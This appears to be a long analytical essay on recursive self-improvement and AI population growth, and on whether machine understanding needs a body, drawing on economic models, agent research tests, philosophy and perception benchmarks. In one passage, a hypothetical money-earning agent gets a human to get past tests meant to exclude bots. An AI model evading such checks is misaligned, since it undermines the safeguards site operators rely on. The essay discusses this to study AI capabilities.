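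Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labour of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing. These models had grown so fast that one such experiment had become more expensive relative to a researcher, even though computing had become cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

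If σ is above 1, whether an explosion happens still depends on *r*. If σ is below 1, extra copies eventually add almost nothing, and progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They do not choose between the estimates, and neither is strong. They lacked yearly figures on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. When they count large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, which makes the near-zero estimate especially doubtful. The worry behind it is still reasonable, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

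*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If improvements help mainly when models keep getting larger, a population with a fixed stock of chips would gain much less from its own discoveries. However, researchers whose computing budgets grew every year had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed budget, so past progress may understate what such a population could find.

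### Tasks that copies cannot do

Tadepalli's more basic objection to the standard model is that it lets quantity replace quality without limit. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Progress needs all of them, and abundant work on one task only partly makes up for scarce work on another.

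If copies can do only some research tasks, adding more of them speeds up research only to a certain point, because the humans doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well one task substitutes for another, copies that can do half of the tasks can speed up research at most sixfold, however many there are. If they can do nine tenths, the limit is about 370-fold. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the limits fall to twofold and tenfold. Speeding up research further requires minds that can do more kinds of work.

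Greater ability alone is not enough either. If a new generation can do more tasks but costs as much to run and does each task no better, a fixed stock of chips has to spread the same work over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and finds that both have to exceed 1 for an explosion. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier, and the return on capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

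The capability estimate relies on work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. On METR's software and research tasks, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. Tadepalli uses the spread of task lengths to estimate that each doubling lets models do about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

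Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent figure as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs come from noisy records of past progress. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so any bottleneck of the kind Whitfill and Wu studied would reduce the chance of an explosion further.

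The high figure for capability depends on the assumption that a task's difficulty is determined by how long it takes, so that a model able to do ten-hour tasks can do every shorter one. But deciding whether a research idea is worth a month's work may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder than a week of programming.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that lack proper support. He mainly criticizes the arguments of Chalmers and those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. He also finds that many of Bostrom's examples describe rapid improvement without giving a reason to expect it, and that others restate the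 conclusion, such as the suggestion that we could be one software insight away from an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom also assumed that AI's resistance to further improvement, which he called recalcitrance, would fall rapidly as the systems got better, citing past rates of progress in hardware and software. According to another *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that fifty years of hardware growth have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising.

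Progress can accelerate despite rising resistance. The exponent β represents that resistance, and progress still accelerates if λ is larger than β. The outcome depends on the size of *r*, and Thorstad's complaint about weak support still applies because the estimates of *r* are close to 1 and uncertain.

His historical argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same programs have improved exponentially if one measures their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Without an agreed scale, we can't accept either Bostrom's doublings or Thorstad's diminishing gains as stated. Copies are easier to count than intelligence is to measure, so forecasts of a very large workforce are more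 reliable than forecasts of minds many times as intelligent as people. A workforce of that size could transform research even if none of its members were cleverer than a good human scientist.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback by tracing how one improvement in AI leads to the next. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling the computing used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. They take *r* to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On these figures, progress sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

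They then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and more recently Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, one extra point leads to a little under 0.6 of a point in the next round and about a third of a point in the one after, so the effect dies away.

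The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A lower figure would make the feedback even weaker. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect probably grew. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

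A burst of acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and it can't get much cheaper until AI also improves the other process.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that is hard to check. They obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The scientists who had written the original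 papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

More labour probably would not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed course. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

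Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Mixing models from different companies may therefore remove fewer shared weaknesses than one would hope.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also ran only one agent at a time on each question, whereas a company could run a thousand and keep the paper that the AI reviewers rated highest. This would work if an occasional agent did the research well, but not if every agent gave up on the hard part on the first day. The team plans further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

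Copies are more useful when a program can score the results. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of small language models. A thousand agents can each try a different change, and the scores show which one to keep.

### One explosion without the other

A population explosion does not require an intelligence explosion. It needs a model useful enough for people to pay for, and either more chips or software that runs on fewer of them. Investors can buy the chips even if *r* is below 1, and the number of instances could keep doubling while each remained as poor at choosing research directions as the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested. These instances would speed up programming, testing and other work with clear measures of success, until the tasks they could not do limited further progress.

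An intelligence explosion without a population explosion is also possible, but less likely. Good's argument requires only one machine at a time. Tadepalli's model requires the total amount of AI research work to grow, but a few minds could do the extra work by becoming larger, faster or better at each task, as Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought. Their owner would have to decide not to copy them, even though a copy takes minutes to make and could start work on the next generation at once. A shortage of chips might force that decision if each generation needed far more computing than the last. Otherwise, an owner who wanted faster research would have a strong reason to run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

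## Whether understanding needs a body

The estimates of population and research speed all start from a first mind with roughly human understanding. Stinson doubts that anyone can make such a mind without giving it senses and a body. Many philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have made similar arguments, but they mean at least three different things by "embodiment".

The constitutive claim is that bodily experience is part of what a concept consists of, so the concept "heavy" includes traces of the strain of lifting things. The developmental claim is that nobody can learn "heavy" without lifting things, whatever form the concept takes afterwards. The weaker, practical claim is that a mind could learn "heavy" from descriptions, videos and equations, but would learn it much faster by lifting things.

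If only the practical claim is true, developing the first mind without a body would take extra data and computing. The developmental claim would also delay only the first mind, perhaps by years. Even the constitutive claim need not slow copying, because the weights would contain the traces of experience. It would be an obstacle only in a stronger version, in which the body has to take part every time the mind uses a concept. Each instance would then need its own body, real or simulated.

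### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters that the reader doesn't know. This is very hard but possible for a person who already speaks another language, and cryptologists have deciphered dead languages in a similar way by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for a learner with no first language, and that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

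Harnad reasons that such a computer handles symbols only by their shapes, that the shapes are arbitrary, and that a symbol cannot get its meaning from other meaningless symbols. Some symbols must therefore connect to something other than symbols. He proposes two kinds of inner representation that could make this connection. The first is a sensory icon, an analogue of the pattern an object casts on the senses, which lets a creature tell one horse from another. The second keeps only the features that separate horses from everything else, so the creature can recognise any horse as a horse. A neural network could learn those features from examples.

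Few words need to be learned through the senses. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can recognise a zebra on first seeing one, if told that it is a horse with stripes, because the new word gets its grounding from the old ones. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues, 2016) treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1 per cent of the words were enough to define all the rest. Someone can define a word without knowing what it stands for, since a definition of "bicycle" doesn't teach anyone to ride one. Still, if Harnad is right, the senses have to supply only a base vocabulary. His scheme also requires sensors more clearly than it requires limbs.

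### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, adapted this worry to language models. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus skilled at statistics taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the line and impersonates one of the castaways. It manages small talk well, but then the other castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, or begs for advice on fighting off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has never seen a coconut, a stick or a bear.

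In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argue that a learner given only words has one side of this relation and cannot work out the other, however skilled it is.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the octopus story so that the castaways may never notice the switch, because language models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. This version leaves open whether the octopus's words mean anything, but it removes the prediction that the octopus will fail. The prediction matters more for a forecast of growth, because an octopus whose catapult instructions work can do the job whatever its words mean. Bender and Koller's octopus had also read only two people's mail,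 while a language model has read the writing of a great many people who have built things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the words can have meaning too. They separate five things called grounding: links from a representation to the world, to the senses, to other words, to what a conversation partner has understood, and to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad's question. His solution ties the word "horse" to an inner image of a horse. They reply that this connects one representation to another without explaining what makes the image an image of horses.

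The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding, in which an internal state refers to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text can satisfy the first condition because its writers saw and handled the things they wrote about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. Training can satisfy the second condition. When developers train a chatbot to answer accurately, training preserves the states that help it give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world.

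Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a neural network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would connect words with sights, sounds and movements far better than any language model does. But like a language model, it would be learning from other people's contact with the world, so the two would differ only in how much information they receive. In a summary for a philosophy blog, they add that a language model does not gain a new ability to refer to things when another program turns its output into a robot's movements. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

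Coelho Mollo and Millière set a low bar for grounding, though. Wolfgang Stegemann, a reader of the blog post, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. They would agree that it doesn't understand, because they say a system can have grounded states without having a mind or understanding language. A system can refer to uranium and know almost nothing about it. Their argument therefore answers Harnad's doubt about whether a machine's symbols can be about anything, but not Stinson's doubt about how much a machine can learn about a world it has never touched.

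Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the approach altogether, arguing that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with that connection but cannot create it. This claim about experience might rule out conscious digital minds, but it doesn't identify a task at which an ungrounded system would fail.

### Skill, and the order in which evolution did things

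The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and in a revised edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). When the first edition appeared, programmers wrote down facts and rules for a computer to follow. Dreyfus pointed out that experienced drivers and chess players seldom consult rules. Beginners follow rules and perform slowly and badly, while experts see what the situation calls for and do it, which he called skilled coping. He also thought that no list of rules could ever be complete, because each rule needs others to determine when it applies. In his view, people escape this regress because their bodies and needs make a few things stand out as relevant, so someone with tired legs notices a chair without searching a list of facts about chairs.

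Dreyfus was largely right about rules, but neural networks learn from examples without anyone writing the rules down. He recognised this by 1992, but argued that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Tests of AI models can count for or against this prediction.

The sociologist Harry Collins offered Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample in a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She had learned most of what she knew from people who read to her, and Sacks found her exceptionally intelligent and well read. Collins inferred that a person needs very little body as long as she takes part in a community through its language. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, one with a front and a back that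 felt things and that other people could move around. Her case makes it hard to maintain that understanding requires years of handling objects. But because every human has a body, no human case can settle whether a mind could do without one entirely.

Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, based his argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) on the history of life. Single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that sensing and moving were the hard part and that language and reasoning were fairly simple once those were in place. He therefore built complete but simple robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer kept a central model of the surroundings, because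 the robot could look at them whenever it needed to.

David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991) that people spend much of their time on things that are not in front of them. Someone planning next year's harvest can't use the world as its own model, because the harvest does not exist yet. The time evolution took to produce an ability is also weak evidence of how hard that ability is to engineer, since natural selection was not directed at producing abilities such as writing. Computers mastered chess long before robots could reliably pick up the pieces, the reverse of the order Brooks recommended.

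Even if Brooks was right that sensing and moving are hard to develop, that difficulty would delay only the first capable machine. Its copies would inherit the solution, much as every newborn animal inherits most of evolution's solution in its genes.

### Metaphors and gut feelings

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson extended the argument from physical skills to abstract thought in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). People speak of understanding as grasping, of time as movement through space, and of more as higher. Lakoff and Johnson trace such metaphors to early experience. For example, a child repeatedly sees the level of milk rise as someone pours more, and comes to link height with amount. If abstract concepts get their structure from bodily ones, a mind with no body would lack those abstract concepts or have different ones. This would affect even mathematics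 and law, where lacking a body might seem to matter least.

People can use a metaphor without having had the experience it came from. Many English speakers who say "broadcast" have never scattered seed by hand. The links that Lakoff and Johnson describe are also easy to see in language itself, where prices climb, temperatures fall, and spirits sink. A reader could learn from enough of these sentences that more goes with up. The reader would not learn what climbing feels like, but it is hard to name a step in arithmetic or contract law that depends on that feeling.

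In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage who reasoned well but made disastrous decisions. He proposed that bodily signals normally mark some options as good and others as bad, and that these patients could no longer use them. This supports the version of the constitutive claim that would slow population growth, because the body seems to take part while the person is deciding. However, Damasio also proposed that the brain can imitate these signals without waiting for the body to produce them, and if an imitation is enough, software can include one.

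Bakshi (2026) weighs this literature in *What General Intelligence Requires*, a preprint that lists embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence. Bakshi is sympathetic to the critics. For example, models that control robots usually learn from text and images before movement, which Bakshi calls an inversion of the way children develop. But Bakshi judges that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". Human beings are the only available example of general intelligence, so it is hard to separate what any such intelligence needs from what people happen to have.

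Bakshi argues that bodily grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. The paper reports no new experiments, and the inversion it describes is a difference in order that may or may not affect what a system can eventually do. Images and video might also supply some of the missing structures. Bakshi cites Harnad's objection that training on pictures only exchanges a Chinese dictionary for an illustrated one, because the model encodes pictures as statistics too. By that standard, it is unclear why signals from a robot's joints would be any better.

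### What blind people know about colour

The philosopher John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century of a blind man who, after much thought, said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took the story to show that people cannot get simple ideas such as colour from words. Psychologists have since found that people blind from birth know a good deal about colour.

In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (1978), Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted students to judge how similar colours were. The judgments of students blind from early life gave much the same arrangement as those of sighted students, close to the colour wheel. The early-blind students knew that orange lies between red and yellow without having seen any of these colours. They could have learned this from language. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that words for neighbouring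 colours may occur together more often than words for distant ones, and they cite tests in which language models also recover the arrangement.

Knowledge of particular facts is patchier. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny had blind and sighted adults sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and order them by size. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people simply remembered what others told them, we would expect them to do well on it. Kim and her colleagues concluded that the blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

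A later study from the same laboratory, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found a similar split. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to name yellow as the colour of a banana, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations.

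A missing sense can also change what a word means to someone. *Language and Experience* (Landau and Gleitman, 1985) describes a blind girl, Kelli, who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When asked to look up, she reached upwards and kept her head still, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces to the ceiling. Her concept of looking involved the body differently from theirs, as one would expect if the constitutive claim were true, but she could still use the word in conversation with sighted people.

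These studies are evidence against the developmental claim for a single sense, at least for knowledge of how colours relate and what they are for. They do not show that language can replace all the senses at once, because the participants could touch, hear and move, and had human brains, which evolved in bodies that could see. The studies also do not show whether anyone can know from words what red looks like, but a digital mind might be able to design a traffic light or mix a paint without that knowledge.

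### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept much of Harnad's demand for grounding but deny that meeting it requires a body. They define grounding as the process by which symbols get consistent meanings from things outside the symbols, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Drawing on five published definitions, they define intelligence as the ability to have goals, predict, understand cause and effect, and learn from experience.

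They then argue that intelligence does not require a body because none of the four abilities does. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics. Having goals requires some way of telling better states from worse, which has to come from outside the symbols but can come from human ratings or the score in a game. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe the results, which it can do in any environment with stable rules, including a purely digital one. Learning from experience does not require a body either, since programs have learned chess and Go through trial and error.

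They illustrate this with an agent that lives on the internet and has the task of earning money. It writes and sells software, tracks which products do best, and asks a cooperative human to transfer funds and get past tests meant to exclude bots. The human supplies no ideas but does provide a body, a bank account and a legal identity, and a million such agents would need a great deal of this help. The agent also learns from websites, customers and prices, which all exist because of people with bodies.

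Ma and Narayanan concede more than their title suggests. They expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build. They also grant that an intuitive feel for physics might be learnable in practice only through a body. They keep their conclusion by denying that intelligence requires this feel, which is correct under their definition. But a population that builds its own robots and chip plants needs to know how materials bend, slip and break, whether or not that knowledge counts as intelligence. Their concessions amount to the practical claim and, for physical work, come close to the developmental one.

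Their point about cause and effect also implies a limit on what recordings can teach, because a recording never responds to the learner. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked around a drum and a harness carried the other along in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to judge depth. A network trained only on recordings of people's lives might have the same trouble as the carried kittens. Those kittens caught up within days once they could move freely, which suggests that they had lacked only a fairly small amount of active practice.

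### What a copy keeps

Suppose that the strongest form of the constitutive claim is true and a mind needs a body in play whenever it thinks, but that a simulated body will do. Each instance then needs some computing for the body, *b*, in addition to the computing for the mind, *c*, and the number of instances becomes

*N* = *C* / (*c* + *b*)

If simulating a body takes as much computing as running the mind, the population is half as large as it would be without bodies. If it takes ten times as much, the population is one eleventh as large. At the growth in capacity that Epoch AI projects, new hardware would make up for the halving in about seven months and for the larger reduction in about two years. The number of robots would limit the number of minds only if simulated bodies were useless.

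If a network has learned properly what its symbols refer to, the symbols in a complete copy should be grounded too. Harnad warned that a free-floating level of symbols, like the software of a computer, would amount to "uprooting our symbols from their intrinsic meanings", but he was objecting to separating symbols from the sensory icons and feature detectors that ground them. A copy of the whole network includes the detectors, so with a camera attached it can pick out a horse the first time it sees one. This ability is part of Harnad's behavioural test, in which a system must discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

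If understanding requires a certain kind of history, copying poses a problem, because a new copy has no past of its own. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact duplicate of him. He held that the duplicate could not mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them. A copied model differs from this duplicate because its internal states exist only as a result of the training that shaped the original. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state has helped the system to persist or reproduce by carrying information. A copied model can meet this condition, since copying a weights file plainly counts as reproduction. Even if Davidson is right, the copy should be able to do whatever the original could, because it runs the same computation. Ma and Narayanan make a similar point about hardware, which an owner can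 replace without changing the result.

People also keep concepts after losing the abilities they used to acquire them. Those who go blind as adults still know what red is. In 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, almost completely paralysed, and he wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking his left eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. Bauby could still see, hear and feel, so he had not lost his body altogether. But he described meals, journeys and embraces he could no longer have, using concepts he had acquired over four decades of moving around. He may well have needed those decades to acquire the concepts, but he kept them when he could no longer move, and a copied mind could keep its concepts in the same way.

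## What AI systems have learned without a body

If concepts depend on bodily experience, a system with no body should do worse on words that involve the senses or movement than on other words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this on about 4,400 English words, using two existing surveys. In one, 829 people rated words for general qualities such as pleasantness, size and how easy the thing is to picture. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses (the sixth being sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five body parts.

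Xu and colleagues then gave the same tasks to four language models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much humans experience each thing. GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness and concreteness each correlated at 0.93 with the human averages, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for hand and arm actions (0.66), though these were among its better results for the senses and movement.

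The researchers also tested whether a model differed from an individual person more than two people differ from each other. GPT-4 passed, meaning it did not clearly differ more, on all seven general qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models failed for every sense and every body part. The test is fairly easy to pass because a model that gives average answers will resemble most individuals more than they resemble one another, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

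GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4's largest gains over GPT-3.5 came on the qualities people associate most closely with sight. How closely people associate a quality with sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in those gains, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch improved too, although neither model had a sense of touch. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and OpenAI had not published the details, so the comparison can't isolate what the images contributed.

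All four models date from 2023. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, did about as well as GPT-4, so the pattern was not limited to one company's training.

### Colours, tones and flavours

An older study casts doubt on the importance of images. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models to rate the similarity between two colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, flavours or instrument sounds. The best model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both colour and loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for instruments. The consonant result is better than it looks, because the judgments of two groups of people correlated at only 0.46.

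GPT-4's advantage over the other two models was 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which pictures do not show. Marjieh and colleagues concluded that better training on text was more likely to be the cause than training on pictures.

The researchers described each colour by a code that states its amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could work out part of the answer by arithmetic. Arithmetic does not explain the results for pitch, however. Western listeners hear two notes an octave (twelve semitones) apart as more similar than notes slightly closer together, and the models' judgments showed the same jump in similarity at exactly twelve semitones.

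Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, removed the codes and used colour names that people had made up, such as "dull teal" and "shark skin". They tested whether colours that look alike to people also lie close together inside six small open models. The match was weak, mostly between 0 and 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1. It was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. Yet the middle layers held enough information to sort colours into categories with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Evidently, a network can hold the information needed to name colours without arranging them as the eye does. The largest of these models has about nine billion weights, under a hundredth as many as Mistral Large 4, so the weak match may not hold for the leading systems.

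Learning from images seems to help networks arrange colours by similarity as people do. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes a comparison of sixteen networks with human judgments of colour similarity. The closest match was CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, without a body.

Text-only models may also contain more information about the senses than they normally use. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave such a model about a thousand captions and measured how often the captions it treated as most alike matched the pictures a vision network treated as most alike. Telling the language model to imagine seeing the scene raised this agreement. Telling it to imagine hearing the scene lowered its agreement with the vision network and raised its agreement with a network trained on sounds. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced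 the agreement, so the model had to supply details that suited the scene.

Wang and colleagues had a text-only model answer yes-or-no questions about pictures it knew only from captions. Telling the model to imagine seeing the pictures had a small practical benefit, raising its accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent.

### Knowing how people feel and mentioning it

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a similar difference between what models can report and what they bring up unasked. In one experiment, 21 models listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", as people had done in an earlier study. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations with other words. They checked whether models and people used the same groups for the same nouns.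 No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models leaned on word associations and seldom mentioned feelings, and larger models matched people no better.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly how strongly a word relates to qualities such as colour, emotion and movement, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. The low scores on free listing therefore come less from missing knowledge than from a difference in how the models use it. This difference may matter to a novelist or a therapist, but probably not to an engineer.

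A small amount of data is also enough to shift the ratings. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. The correlation between how the model's ratings grouped words and how the human ratings did rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the English results, and training only on ratings for the senses somewhat improved the results for movement.

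However, a version that learned from questions and answers improved much less when Wu and colleagues asked it for ratings. The format should have mattered less if the model had gained a general understanding of touch or smell, so it had learned at least partly how people fill in a particular questionnaire. The correlation for taste was only 0.56, perhaps because people give most words a taste rating near zero, which leaves little to learn from.

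### Sofas, cups and parked cars

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict what happens when things move, which a survey of words cannot do. The model is given one picture and a description of a movement that has not happened, then has to answer a question about the result, such as whether moving the sofa would block the corridor. Some of the pictures come from simulated homes. Others come from videos of robots moving objects on tables, where the researchers can use later frames to work out the answer.

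On the real tables, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, answered 89.9 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 77.2 per cent for people. In the simulated homes, Astra scored 60.2 per cent and people scored 64.2 per cent. That gap is too small to tell which did better, because the human score rests on only 120 answers and has a standard error of more than four points. Astra still had some difficulty inferring the outcome of a change, as it scored 3.1 points higher on the real scenes when it could see the outcome.

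FlowBench also shows how much a model can learn from simulation. Liu and colleagues used a program to generate 420,000 practice questions from about ten thousand artificial houses. Training on these questions raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 46.9 to 76.3 per cent on the simulated test, well above the human figure. Its score on real scenes rose from 42.7 to 59.6 per cent, although it had trained only on artificial ones. The improvement carried over only partly to real scenes, but the training didn't require a robot or a person to label the scenes.

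Models do much worse than people on a test of what people infer at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about images and short videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone has stopped running for a bus. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly, and Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6 per cent. On the physical and spatial questions alone, people scored 94.9 per cent and Astra again scored 53.6 per cent. Without the images and videos, Astra scored only 6.6 per cent overall, so guessing from the wording explains little of its performance.

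The human figure is partly due to how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions whose answers every reviewer agreed on, which removed 85 per cent of the drafts. This makes the questions clear, but it also favours ones people find easy. FlowBench calculates its answers from the positions of objects, so it doesn't favour easy questions in this way, which may partly explain why people do so much worse on it.

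When models failed on questions about what fits or what someone can reach, more than half of the errors came from misjudging size. Children presumably learn to judge size by squeezing through gaps and dropping things into boxes. But scores on the whole test are rising quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 per cent, and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0 per cent.

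People also scored well above AI models on two benchmarks from earlier in the year, *VGenST-Bench* (2026) and *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), though the models tested now have stronger successors. The widest gap in *Show, Don't Tell*, 51 points, was in working out how a scene looks from another position.

| Test, 2026 | What it covers | People | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VGenST-Bench*, May | Space and time in generated videos | 99.0% | 85.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
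| *Show, Don't Tell*, July | Spatial perception, understanding and reasoning | 87.8% | 61.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| Guo and colleagues, October | Physical and spatial inference at a glance | 94.9% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
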